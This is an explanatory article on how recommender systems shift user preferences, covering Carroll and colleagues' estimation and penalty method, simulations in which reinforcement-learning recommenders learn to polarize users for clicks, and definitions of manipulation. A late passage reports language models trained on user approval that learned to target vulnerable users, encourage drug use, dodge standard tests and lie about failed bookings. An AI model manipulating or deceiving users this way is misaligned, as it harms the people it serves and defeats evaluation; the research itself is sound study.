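# Estimating and penalizing the preference shifts that recommender systems cause

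## What recommenders optimize and what counts as a preference shift

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person sees, such as videos in a feed, products on a shop's front page or posts in a timeline, from a collection too large to look through. People choose from what it shows them, and what they see can also change what they want. Since about 2020, several researchers have tried to estimate and limit this change. Their methods use records of past use to learn how people's tastes move, forecast how a new recommender would affect those tastes before a company deploys it, and penalize the recommender in training when the forecast strays far from a course the designers trust.

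### Slates, policies and engagement

Suppose Maria opens a video app every evening. The app shows her ten videos, she picks one, and the app shows her ten more. The set of items on her screen at one step is a *slate*. The recommender's *policy* is the rule that chooses the next slate based on every slate she has seen and every choice she has made. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, the central paper on the subject, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) write the policy as π, the slate at step t as s_t and the chosen item as x_t. The policy π then produces s_{t+1} from all the slates and choices through step t. Maria and her brother can get quite different screens from the same policy because their histories differ, and a company that replaces its policy changes the future screens of all its users at once.

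*Engagement* is the measured response that designers train the recommender to increase, such as clicks, minutes watched or saves. A *myopic* recommender maximizes only the next response. A *long-horizon* recommender maximizes a total over many steps, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where each r is the response at one step and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later responses count. With γ = 0, only the first term remains and the recommender is myopic. Designers usually train long-horizon recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favor those that lead to more total reward.

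For example, Maria might click on a video whose title oversells it, feel cheated, and stay away the next day. Myopic training rewards the recommender for the click and ignores her absence, while long-horizon training counts both. Long-horizon training also counts later clicks that result from changes in Maria's preferences, so it can reward the recommender for changing them.

Large platforms now train recommenders for long-term engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing service, does this. Pinterest wants users to come back, but return visits are rare, arrive late, and are hard to credit to any one recommendation, so the team looked for behaviour within a session that predicts return. Saving images and following a chain of related images predicted return,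 but clicking widely and shallowly did not once the team allowed for how much each user had been shown. The team then added predictions of this later behaviour to the scores that rank candidate images. Tests on the related-images feed and on notifications compared the new ranker with a control that predicted only immediate engagement. Sessions with at least one meaningful action, such as a save or a search, rose by 0.15% on the feed and 0.14% on notifications. Pinterest has also put the method into its home feed and search.

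Most of this is ordinary prediction, without reinforcement learning, and the rewards mostly cover only the rest of the session. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the link between deep sessions and return visits is a correlation. Other companies use reinforcement learning. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform that compared a reinforcement-learning policy with a greedy one-step policy. The test directly compares long-horizon and myopic training, though the longer horizon is still a single session. The reinforcement-learning policy increased watches of at least ten seconds by 15.81%. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that was trained for the long-run value of the tie between a viewer and a creator. In a test on a fifth of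 the users of the short-video feed, weekly retention rose by 0.021%, which the paper describes as a large gain at that scale.

Figures like these show that long-horizon training is in use and raises engagement, but not whether the extra engagement came from finding videos that better suited Maria's existing preferences or from a change in those preferences.

### What a preference is in these models

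Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at step t as a vector u_t, a list of numbers. Each item is also a vector, x, of the same length. The item's value to the user at that step is the dot product u_t · x, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

Suppose the first number stands for cooking and the second for running, and in January Maria's preferences are (3, 1). An item's value to her is the dot product of its vector and her preferences. A plain recipe at (1, 0) has value 3, a marathon diary at (0, 1) has value 1, and a video on what runners eat for dinner at (0.5, 0.5) has value 2. If her preferences have become (1, 3) by June, the recipe has value 1, the diary 3, and the video still 2. In the model, engagement is the same dot product for the item she chooses. A real platform observes only clicks or minutes watched, not her preferences or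 the value she gets.

The example also shows why engagement is a poor measure of preference change. Maria's choice of a recipe in January and her choice of a marathon diary in June each contribute 3, so the totals are the same even though her preferences have reversed. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

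A user's preferences, u_t, are part of a larger *internal state*, z_t, which holds everything about the user that affects future behaviour. This includes beliefs, such as Maria's expectations about what the app will show her next. The slate at each step helps change the internal state, and the preferences change with it. Carroll and colleagues assume that z_t exists and changes in some unknown way, but they do not try to describe it in full. They also assume that the user's choice at each step depends on u_t, with some randomness.

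This notion of preference is narrow, because u_t covers only Maria's disposition to pick one thing over another from the slate in front of her. She may also want to be asleep by eleven, or think on reflection that she watches too many videos of any kind, but u_t includes neither wish. Carroll and colleagues describe it as "a latent for instantaneous behavior", where a latent is a hidden variable, and list its failure to capture long-term preferences among their limitations. So a shift in u_t need not be a change in Maria's values, and a recommender could disrupt her sleep without shifting u_t.

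Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the paper's four authors, uses "preference" far more broadly elsewhere. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes human preferences as ranging over "lotteries over complete futures", meaning gambles whose outcomes are entire courses the world might take. Worries about machines that change what people want usually concern preferences of this broader kind, while the paper's mathematics concerns what someone would click on next.

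The definition also covers preference changes regardless of their cause. If Maria watches a good documentary, learns something true about distance running and likes running videos more afterwards, u_t has changed, just as it would have if the app had worn her down with repetition. Carroll and colleagues expect real preferences to change partly through beliefs about the world, so the definition includes shifts caused by information. Showing that a given shift is bad requires a separate argument.

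### What looks like a shift in the logs

An *induced preference shift* is a change in a user's preferences that the recommender's policy causes. Logs record slates and choices but not preferences, and several other causes can produce much the same logs. For example, if running videos made up 8% of Maria's choices in January and 57% in June, the logs alone might not show whether the recommender changed her preferences.

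The slates may account for all of the change in Maria's clicks. Suppose she is always three times as likely to pick any given recipe as any given running video. From a slate of eight recipes and two running videos, she picks a running video about 8% of the time (2 chances in 26). From a slate of two recipes and eight running videos, she picks one about 57% of the time (8 in 14), even though her preferences are the same. A record of clicks is therefore nearly useless for detecting preference shifts unless it includes the slates they came from.

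The menu often changes because the system has learned more about what the user already likes. Maria may have liked running since school, but the app started her off on recipes and rarely gave her a chance to show it. One week it promotes a race, she watches, and the policy adjusts. This changes the app's estimate of her preferences without changing the preferences themselves. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo and Yao, 2026) offers this kind of explanation for a field experiment on a short-video platform, where a campaign meant to reduce late-night viewing instead raised it by 14.75%. According to the paper, the promoted content met a demand that already existed, and the algorithm updated on it.

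One of Pinterest's rewards is harder to classify. Wang and colleagues train the home-feed ranker with double weight on images that a user engages with but that are far from all of that user's established interests. The share of weekly users active in two or more areas of interest rose by 0.18%. Some of those users presumably found something they would always have liked, while others may have acquired a new taste, and engagement counts can't distinguish the two groups.

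In principle, a platform could test whether Maria's preferences have shifted by showing her the January slate again in June, enough times to average out chance. If she chooses from it as she did before, her preferences have not changed, and any other change in her choices comes from the app showing her different slates. Platforms hardly ever repeat slates like this, so researchers make the comparison with a *choice model*, an assumed rule for how likely each choice is given the slate and the preferences.

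The last change that can look like a preference shift is a change in who uses the app. Imagine 92 people who watch only recipes and 8 who watch only running videos. Half of the recipe watchers leave and 53 runners join. The running share of all viewing goes from 8% to 57%, though no one's taste has changed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses two terms from statistics to distinguish a change in users from a change in their interests. *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs a system receives, such as which people use a recommender. *Concept shift* is a change in the response to a given input, such as what a given user is interested in. The paper's example of covariate shift is a media outlet whose inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, so that a recommender's performance seems to improve.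 For concept shift, it cites evidence that seeing a fake news story makes people rate it as more accurate afterwards, which presumably makes them more interested in such stories.

Only concept shift counts as a preference shift here. Carroll and colleagues follow the same people over time and estimate each user's preferences before averaging, which keeps changes in the audience from being mistaken for changes in individual preferences.

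Krueger and colleagues also coin the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a system's inputs that its own outputs cause. They contrast it with the shift that a crash-prediction program trained on summer data faces when it first meets a snowy road, since the program did not cause the snow. Auto-induced shift includes more than changes in preference. A recommender that drives moderate readers away causes one without altering anybody's taste. A real change of taste may also have nothing to do with the recommender. If a friend signed Maria up for a marathon in March and her preferences changed as a result, the app only adapted to the change. Calling a shift induced means comparing it with what would have happened under some other policy, and we cannot observe the same person under both.

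### Where the research came from

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argued that for algorithms that maximize clicks, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," not simply to find what the user likes to click on. He added that people with more extreme political views are easier to predict, so an algorithm can get more clicks by pushing users toward such views.

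In the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) doubted that this was already happening. He accepted the argument in principle but thought that any gain from changing users would be hard to detect amid noise and the much larger gain from showing them what they already liked. He also objected that introducing someone to a new channel, which makes them likely to click on its later videos, is different from changing what they want. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, in which people click on extreme content, the algorithm serves more of it, and they become more extreme. The definition still counts this as an induced preference shift, even though the algorithm gains nothing from the change itself. That is useful because a designer would want to know about the shift in either case.

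Five months later, Russell and three colleagues published a seven-page first version of a remedy, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021). They accepted that long-horizon training creates the incentive Russell described. They decided against keeping recommenders myopic, partly because they thought this would hold back capable systems and partly because myopic systems can also push preferences in bad directions. The same four published the full paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. At that point, they wrote, nobody had yet measured the extent of undesirable or manipulative influence in practice.

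Earlier researchers analysed platforms' existing logs, experimented on real users, or simulated users whose tastes changed by rules the researchers had written themselves. Simulation lets researchers test a new recommender without exposing anyone to it, but with hand-written rules the results are only as accurate as the researchers' guess about how people change. The 2022 paper also uses simulation, but tries to learn the rules from logs of the slates users saw and the choices they made.

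It proposes three steps, all before deployment. Designers first estimate the shifts a candidate policy would induce by training a model on past interactions and using it to predict what users would choose, and come to prefer, under the new policy. They then judge those shifts. Because engagement doesn't help with this, Carroll and colleagues measure how far the predicted preferences depart from "safe shifts", which are preference changes the designers have some reason to trust. Finally, designers can train the recommender against that measure, so that it accepts slightly lower engagement to stay close to the safe shifts. For Maria's app, this would mean predicting in January how a new policy is likely to change her tastes by June, and changing the policy if the predicted change looks wrong.

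## User tampering: when changing the user pays

*User tampering* occurs when a recommender influences its users' preferences as a means to higher reward. Not every preference shift is tampering, since a recommender can also change Maria's tastes without increasing its reward. Tampering can arise without an engineer designing the system to do it.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) named user tampering, defined it formally and demonstrated it in a simulation. Until then it was mostly Russell's hypothesis, which has four premises: what people see changes what they want, some preferences lead to more engagement than others, training counts later engagement, and the learning algorithm connects early recommendations with later clicks. If any premise fails, a recommender may still change a user's tastes, but it won't have learned to do so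 because the change increases engagement.

### Testing the premises

The weak claim that content can change preferences is hard to deny. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, cite work in which changes to recommender algorithms affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences. But the user tampering argument needs a regular effect that a policy can exploit, and the evidence for that is less consistent. Evans and Kasirzadeh rely on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that showing people political posts from the opposing side can make them more polarized. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis that builds on Evans and Kasirzadeh's paper, compares this with a Facebook experiment in which exposure to opposing views reduced polarization. However, Bail's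 study measured how far apart people's opinions are, while the Facebook experiment measured how much people dislike the other side.

Sparr's own simulation is a good test of whether user tampering requires some preferences to yield more clicks than others, because it has malleable users and long-horizon training but hardly any such difference in clicks. Each simulated user has a political belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and posts come in seven categories from far left to far right. A post close to the user's belief pulls the belief toward it, and a distant one pushes it away. The chance of a click depends on the distance between post and belief, not on where the user stands, so a far-left user who sees far-left posts yields about as many clicks as a centrist who sees centrist ones. Sparr trained an agent by reinforcement learning to get clicks over as many as 500 recommendations,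 and the average shift in belief was low. Users did gather into narrower groups around the population's two existing peaks, which moved them further apart on average but left fewer with extreme views.

Sparr then changed the reward. One agent received a point only for clicks on far-left or far-right posts, and another only for clicks on the three middle categories. In a test population of 1,000 users, the first agent moved users a long way toward the two extremes, and the second moved them a long way toward the center. With users slightly to the left or right, the polarizing agent began with posts that matched their views and later showed them more extreme ones. It did worst with centrists, close to half of whom left the platform.

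The polarizing and depolarizing agents lost little engagement. Their click rates were 59% and 51%, compared with 60% for the agent that earned a point for every click and 17% for random recommendations. Sparr takes the lower click rates, along with somewhat more users leaving, as a strong argument against deploying such agents. That seems too optimistic for the polarizing agent, which lost only about one click per hundred recommendations. Such a small loss would hardly deter an owner with a political motive, and a manager who watched only the click rate might not notice that the users' politics had changed.

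The platforms described above do train for later engagement, but mostly within a single session. Carroll, Chan and colleagues write that many platforms seem to be considering reinforcement learning on longer-term measures, originally in part to reduce clickbait. Ironically, they note, a longer horizon also allows slow forms of manipulation, which are harder to detect. Even when the training code uses a short horizon, engineers retrain and tune their systems repeatedly and keep the versions that do best for the company. Over months, this selection can favor changes in users that no single training run would reward. Krueger and colleagues raised this possibility and tested it in simulations.

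Even if changing users would raise a recommender's score, training may never find a policy that does it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list limited data, insufficient training, low capacity and convergence on a local optimum as reasons why a system might not act on an incentive it has. Similarly, zdgroff suspects that any gain from changing users would disappear in the noise. Sparr trained the polarizing agent on a million episodes with a reward that explicitly specified the desired outcome, while the plain-click agent stopped improving after 150,000 iterations. It is harder for a recommender to learn the value of polarizing people from clicks alone.

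### When a detour pays

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Suppose Maria follows politics on the app and clicks 40% of the posts that match her leanings and 10% of the posts that oppose them. One opposing post then annoys her enough to harden her views, and from then on she clicks 44% of matching posts.

Showing her the opposing post loses 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 expected clicks immediately and gains 0.44 − 0.40 = 0.04 at every later step. The gains make up for the loss after 0.30 / 0.04 = 7.5 later steps, so showing the post increases total expected clicks if she sees at least eight more posts. A myopic recommender never shows it, because it counts the immediate loss but none of the later gains. A recommender that counts the rest of the session won't show it either if sessions usually end after five or six posts.

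Discounting also makes tampering less worthwhile. If Maria keeps scrolling indefinitely, the discounted later gains total 0.04γ + 0.04γ² + … = 0.04γ / (1 − γ), which exceeds 0.30 only when γ is above about 0.88.

The hardening also has to last for tampering to gain clicks. Suppose a fifth of the effect wears off at each step, so that the gains are 0.04, 0.032, 0.0256 and so on. They never add up to more than 0.20, so the detour loses clicks however long the horizon. A long horizon is necessary for tampering but not sufficient. Tampering also depends on how much one recommendation changes a person, how long the change lasts, and how many more clicks the changed person gives.

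### The path through the user's interests

Evans and Kasirzadeh start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for reinforcement learning. At each step the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to the outcome. For a news recommender, the state is mainly a record of recent recommendations and the clicks they received, the action is the next article to recommend, and the reward is a click or some other observable response.

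They argue that this description is incomplete. Suppose Alice and Bob are students who have just joined a platform. It recommends the same three articles about student politics to each of them, and both click all three. Alice cares about politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's record of the two is identical, yet Alice is more likely to click an article on federal politics. The state alone can't explain the difference, so the model needs another variable for each user's actual preferences, opinions and interests, which the recommender never observes. Evans and Kasirzadeh write this variable as θ^T_t, where T stands for "transition" and t is the time step. It is shortened here to θ_t.

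They then draw a *causal influence diagram*, a graph that shows what affects what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximizes, and circles for all other variables. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that the variable at its start can affect the one at its end. An arrow into a square means that the agent knows the value of the variable at its start when it decides.

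In this diagram, the recommendation at step t, A_t, affects reward through two kinds of path. In the first, the recommendation affects the next record of clicks, which affects the reward. This is how a recommender normally gets reward for recommending something the user likes. In the second, the recommendation affects the user's interests at the next step, θ_{t+1}, which affect the following record of clicks, S_{t+2}, and so the reward that depends on it, R_{t+1}. On this path, the recommender gets more reward later by changing the user's interests.

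Evans and Kasirzadeh say an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable when the variable lies on a path from a decision to a reward, so that the agent can affect its reward by affecting the variable. They use the term *instrumental goal* only when the agent can affect the variable and a particular change in it would raise expected reward.

The difference matters because the arrows show only possible effects. The account draws on the method of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that a diagram can establish the absence of an instrumental goal but never its presence. An arrow from θ_{t+1} to S_{t+2} means that interests can affect clicks, but the actual effect might be zero. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that if a path runs from a decision through some variable to a reward, at least one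 model with that graph contains an incentive to control the variable. Other models with the same graph may contain none. Sparr's plain-click agent is close to such a case, because the path existed but shifting users' interests added almost nothing to the agent's reward.

Evans and Kasirzadeh therefore give two definitions. Tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests at one or more steps. This depends on what the best possible policy would gain, so a recommender can meet the condition without ever influencing anyone. The second definition concerns the policy that training produces. A recommender *exploits* tampering if, in at least one state, its learned policy π picks a different action from π′, the policy that the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' interests.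 To test this for Maria's app, we would train it twice, once with users whose tastes respond to the slates and once with users whose tastes don't, and look for a situation in which the two versions recommend different things.

The second definition lets a designer check for tampering by comparing two trained systems, but it covers more than its name suggests. Suppose an oversold video would put Maria off a topic she likes. A long-horizon recommender learns to avoid such videos, while one trained on people whose interests never change has no incentive to. Because their policies differ, the first recommender counts as exploiting tampering, even though it avoids putting Maria off the topic. The policies need to differ in only one state, so chance differences between two training runs could also meet the definition, unless someone repeats the training often enough to rule them out.

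### Why it counts as transition tampering

Engineers had already studied a related problem called *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing the intended task. Everitt and colleagues distinguish interference with the reward function from interference with the information the function receives. Their examples include a hypothetical agent that sends itself an update in which every outcome earns the maximum reward, and real rats that pressed a button wired to their brains' pleasure centers until they forgot to eat. They suggest that, if Russell is right about social media, current algorithms already tamper with their reward process.

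Evans and Kasirzadeh instead classify user tampering as a form of *transition tampering*. In their model, the reward function is a fixed rule that gives 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and nothing the recommender does to Maria changes it. Maria decides whether to click, but she is part of the environment, not the reward function. Her interests determine how likely each next state is, so they are a hidden parameter of the transition function, the rule by which the world moves from state to state.

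The classification determines which remedies are available. The remedies that Everitt and colleagues propose for reward-function tampering assume that no arrow in the diagram runs directly from the hidden parameter at one step to the state at the next. This condition, called "privacy" or "uninformativity", requires the state to carry no information about the parameter. A designer can stop an agent from gaining by rewriting its own reward rule, but if the parameter also affects later states, the agent can still gain by changing the parameter to reach better states.

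A recommender can't meet that condition, because its state is a record of clicks, and clicks depend on interests. If the designers removed everything from the record that reflected Maria's interests, the system couldn't learn how she responded to earlier recommendations, and the designers would have no reason to use reinforcement learning.

From this, Evans and Kasirzadeh conclude that tampering is almost unavoidably learnable for any commercially viable media recommender built entirely with reinforcement learning. A company could avoid this only by rewarding the system for something other than observable engagement, which they think no platform would accept, or by giving up on later rewards. But the diagram shows only that tampering could increase the reward, not that it does. They also don't consider keeping engagement in the reward and subtracting a penalty for shifting preferences, which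 the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues tried on simulated users. With a large enough penalty, the path in the diagram would remain, but tampering would no longer increase the total reward.

### Thirty political posts

To test whether an algorithm would change users' interests to get more clicks, Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated a small political feed. At each of 30 steps, the recommender shows one post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the user either clicks it or doesn't. Each user has a separate click probability for each source. The five types of user start with these probabilities:

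| Simulated user | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Preferences change by a single rule, adapted from Bail's findings. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the probability that this user clicks left-wing posts is multiplied by a *polarization factor*, and the same happens in reverse for right-wing users. The factor is a random number between 1.01 and 1.10, so the average increase is 5.5%. Evans and Kasirzadeh capped click probabilities at 0.75 because users who clicked everything from their own side seemed unrealistic. The formal rule requires only that the factor average more than 1, but its size matters. Showing the strong-left user an opposing post loses 0.30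 clicks and raises later clicks by 0.022 per step, so the recommender recovers the loss after about 14 steps. If the average factor were 1.01, recovering the loss would take 75 steps, but an episode has only 30.

The recommender learned by Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error the total reward that follows each action in each state. Evans and Kasirzadeh chose the version without neural networks because it provably converges on the best policy. A neural network might have not tampered only because it had learned a worse policy. The agent observed how many posts from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked, but not the user's type. The discount factor was 0.999, so a click at the end of an episode counted almost as much as one at the start.

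After training, they ran the learned policy for 10,000 episodes with each type of user. For the two left-wing types, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of an episode showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users clicked one time in ten. For the remaining half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users had become keener on. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped.

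The timing of the switch fits the break-even arithmetic. As a user becomes more polarized, each opposing post loses more clicks, because it replaces a post that the user is now more likely to click. Seven or eight opposing posts take the strong-left user from 0.40 to about 0.60 on average. At that point, another one loses 0.50 clicks and gains 0.033 per step, so it needs about 15 more steps to break even. The recommender switched at the midpoint of the episode, when about 15 steps were left.

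The recommender showed centrists posts in proportion to their starting preferences, with no polarizing phase. The rule for changing preferences doesn't apply to users who favor the centrist source, so polarizing them could not have increased the recommender's reward. This makes centrists a rough control group, since the polarizing phase appeared only for users with whom it could increase the reward.

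Evans and Kasirzadeh also saw the same three phases with four types of user that weren't in the recommender's training, so the policy hadn't simply memorized what to show five particular users. Two of the new types were more extreme than any in the table. The extreme left-winger, for example, clicked half of all left-wing posts from the start. The other two were "anti-centrists", who liked both wings better than the center. The right-leaning one started with click probabilities of 0.20 for left-wing posts, 0.05 for centrist ones and 0.35 for right-wing ones.

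### How much the simulation can show

The researchers built the polarization effect in themselves. They describe the rule as a significant simplification, included to see whether an agent would exploit such an effect if one existed. The result is good evidence on that narrower question, because the algorithm had no built-in information that opposing posts polarize people, yet it learned to use them even though doing so lowered its immediate reward.

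But the simulation favors tampering. Polarization never wears off, users don't get bored or leave after a run of posts they dislike, and the only possible change in users benefits the recommender. Sparr's users could leave, and the polarizing agent lost about half the centrists. A real platform that showed people unwelcome posts for a quarter of their visit might lose them before it benefited from changing them.

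Evans and Kasirzadeh compared the learned policy with a crude baseline that recommends at random for the first ten steps and then sticks to whichever source has the best record so far. The baseline earned similar rewards without deliberate tampering. They think this makes the finding more worrying, because repeated training still led to the tampering policy every time.

The same fact also suggests that tampering gained little. Showing the strong-left user seven or eight opposing posts loses about 2.25 clicks, and the 15 matching posts that follow draw about 9 clicks instead of 6. The net gain is roughly 0.7 of a click, on top of about 11 in an episode without tampering. Q-learning found that gain in a world with three actions and five kinds of people. On a real platform with millions of items and noisy users, it might be very hard for training to attribute a gain of that size per person to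 posts shown much earlier. Yet a rise of about 6% in clicks would be very large for a company like Pinterest, whose gains from its new rewards were well below 1%.

The baseline is also a poor measure of what tampering adds, because its random posts can polarize users too. About three of its ten posts oppose the user's views, which is enough to raise the strong-left user's click probability from 0.40 to about 0.48. A cleaner comparison would train a second agent with the polarization factor fixed at 1, then run its policy on users who do polarize. This is close to what the second definition requires. Evans and Kasirzadeh instead infer exploitation from the pattern of the agent's recommendations, which is reasonable given how strange it is to show left-wing users a run of right-wing posts.

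### Influence, tampering and manipulation

Some tampering would look harmless to most people. Evans and Kasirzadeh imagine a platform on which posts about a certain singer draw unusually high engagement because her fans like to argue in the comments. The recommender learns to show those posts to people who have no interest in her, since some of them will become fans. They also imagine a recommender that shows people basketball posts before a drink advertisement featuring someone who has just played basketball, because the combination gets more clicks. In both cases the recommender changes people's interests because doing so increases engagement. It is much less clear whether the new fans have been wronged.

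Carroll, Chan and colleagues separate four things people may mean when they call an AI system manipulative. *Incentive* is whether influencing people raises the system's reward in training. *Intent* is whether the system behaves as if it had reasoned or planned about how the influence would affect its objective. This definition makes no claim about minds. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The last is *harm*. If Maria knows that the app is trying to interest her in running and agrees to it, they would call that persuasion. If she knows and doesn't agree, they would call it coercion.

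They object to an earlier paper that equated manipulation with "any significant change in preference", since people also change on their own and often for the better. They also criticize Evans and Kasirzadeh, along with Krueger and colleagues, for treating all intentional influence as manipulative even when it does no harm. Their counterexample is a program that chooses the order of math exercises. It has an incentive to change what students believe, it acts on that incentive, and it would be useless if it didn't. A person could also reasonably ask a recommender to get them interested in mathematics.

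The criticism is fair to the language Evans and Kasirzadeh use, since they describe tampering from the start as manipulation of users. It applies less to their definitions, which mention neither manipulation nor harm. Read literally, those definitions cover influence that serves the recommender's reward, whether or not that influence is bad, so prohibiting everything they cover would be a mistake.

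Incentive is also easy to confuse with intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from controlling a variable. A recommender can have the incentive without acting on it, and the feedback loop that zdgroff's commenter described doesn't require the incentive.

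Chat models can learn to exploit users even when trained over a very short horizon. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot as they would to a therapist, about topics such as drug use, and some approved when it encouraged the habit. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognize them from cues in the conversation and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference from the original model. Filtering the training data with a second model helped in some settings, but in another, a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings began to talk customers out of booking instead. The models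 mostly exploited weaknesses the simulated users already had, rather than creating new preferences. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and training over as many as ten steps didn't make the harm significantly worse, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They ran no experiments with real users.

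## Estimating preferences that are never observed

Evans and Kasirzadeh could measure exactly how polarized their simulated users became because they had set the users' click probabilities themselves. A real platform has only logs of the slates it showed and the choices users made, so any estimate of how its recommender changes preferences has to start from those logs.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, compare this kind of task to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long each ping takes to return, but converting that time into a distance requires the speed of sound in the water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Similarly, more clicks help a program predict clicks, but inferring what people prefer also requires a model of how preferences produce clicks. Carroll and colleagues assume such a model in advance and learn from the logs how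 preferences change.

### If the designer knew how people change

Suppose first that a designer knows how slates change preferences but not what the preferences are. The preferences can then be estimated with a *hidden Markov model*, in which an unobserved state changes over time and produces observable signals. The model consists of the probability of each starting state, the probability of moving from one state to another, and the probability of each observation in each state. *Detecting Changes in User Preferences using Hidden Markov Models* (2018) applies it to recommendation. In that paper's model, the next state depends only on the current one, so what the app shows has no effect on how preferences change.

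Carroll and colleagues make the next state depend on the slate s_t too. They write the transition as P(z_{t+1} | z_t, s_t), where z_t is the user's internal state, including the preferences u_t. Because slates differ from step to step, the transition probabilities do as well, which makes the model non-homogeneous.

What the designer observes is a choice, so the model also needs a choice rule. Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit, a standard formula for choices among alternatives:

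P(x_t = x | s_t, u_t) ∝ P(s_t = x) · exp(β x·u_t)

The left side is the probability that a user with preferences u_t picks item x from slate s_t. On the right, P(s_t = x) is x's share of the slate, x·u_t is the item's value to the user, and β sets how closely choices follow value. The two sides are only proportional (∝), so to get probabilities we compute the right side for every item and divide each result by the total. When β = 0, users pick items in proportion to their share of the slate, and when β is very large, they almost always pick the most valuable item. If the slate is a list of different items, the share is the same for every item on the list and zero for all others.

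Suppose an app carries only politics, at (1, 0), and sport, at (0, 1). Every user is either a politics fan with preferences (1, 0) or a sport fan with preferences (0, 1), and β = 1. An item on a fan's own topic gets a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.72, and an item on the other topic gets e⁰ = 1. On a slate split evenly between the two topics, a politics fan clicks politics with probability 2.72 / 3.72 ≈ 0.73. On a slate that is 80% politics, a sport fan's weights are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for politics and 0.2 × 2.72 ≈ 0.54 for sport, so the sport fan clicks politics with probability 0.8 / 1.34 ≈ 0.60.

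| Chance of clicking politics | Even slate | Slate that is 80% politics |
|---|---|---|
| Politics fan | 73% | 92% |
| Sport fan | 27% | 60% |

A sport fan's politics clicks thus more than double when the slate changes, although the fan likes politics no better than before.

Now Sam joins the app, and the designer thinks Sam is equally likely to be either kind of fan. Sam gets an even slate and clicks politics. Politics fans do this 73% of the time and sport fans 27%, so Bayes' rule raises the probability that Sam is a politics fan from 0.5 to 0.73. A probability distribution like this over someone's possible preferences is called a *belief*. The chance that Sam clicks politics on another even slate is 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.61. If the first slate had been 80% politics, the click would have been weaker evidence, because sport fans often click politics there too, and the probability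 that Sam is a politics fan would have risen only to 0.61.

If the policy chose the slate from the logged history alone, the slate adds no evidence about which kind of fan Sam is, because the policy would have shown the same slate to either kind. If the policy also used something missing from the log, such as Sam's search history, the slate would contain information that this calculation ignores.

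So far nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose that a sport fan who sees a slate of 80% politics has a 10% chance of becoming a politics fan by the next step, and that preferences change in no other way. If Sam clicks politics on such a slate, the click raises the designer's belief that Sam is a politics fan from 0.50 to 0.61. The chance of conversion then adds a tenth of the remaining 0.39, which brings the belief to 0.65. The rise to 0.61 reflects what the designer has learned about Sam, and the further rise to 0.65 reflects a predicted change in Sam.

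Exact inference in the full model alternates the same two calculations:

P(z_t | record through t) ∝ P(x_t | s_t, u_t) · P(z_t | record through t−1)

P(z_{t+1} | record through t) = Σ P(z_{t+1} | z_t, s_t) · P(z_t | record through t), summed over every possible z_t

To forecast, the designer drops the first line, because there are no future clicks to learn from, and repeats the second with the slates that a new policy would show. After nine more slates of 80% politics, the probability that Sam is a politics fan reaches 0.86, while after nine even slates it stays at 0.65. Most policies react to clicks, so the designer also has to average over the slates that different clicks would lead to.

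No one could make a better estimate from the same record. Carroll and colleagues can do this calculation because they wrote the rules for how their simulated users change, and they use it as an oracle to compare with their learned estimator. For real people, nobody knows the transition probabilities or even what an internal state should contain.

### Training on choices instead of preferences

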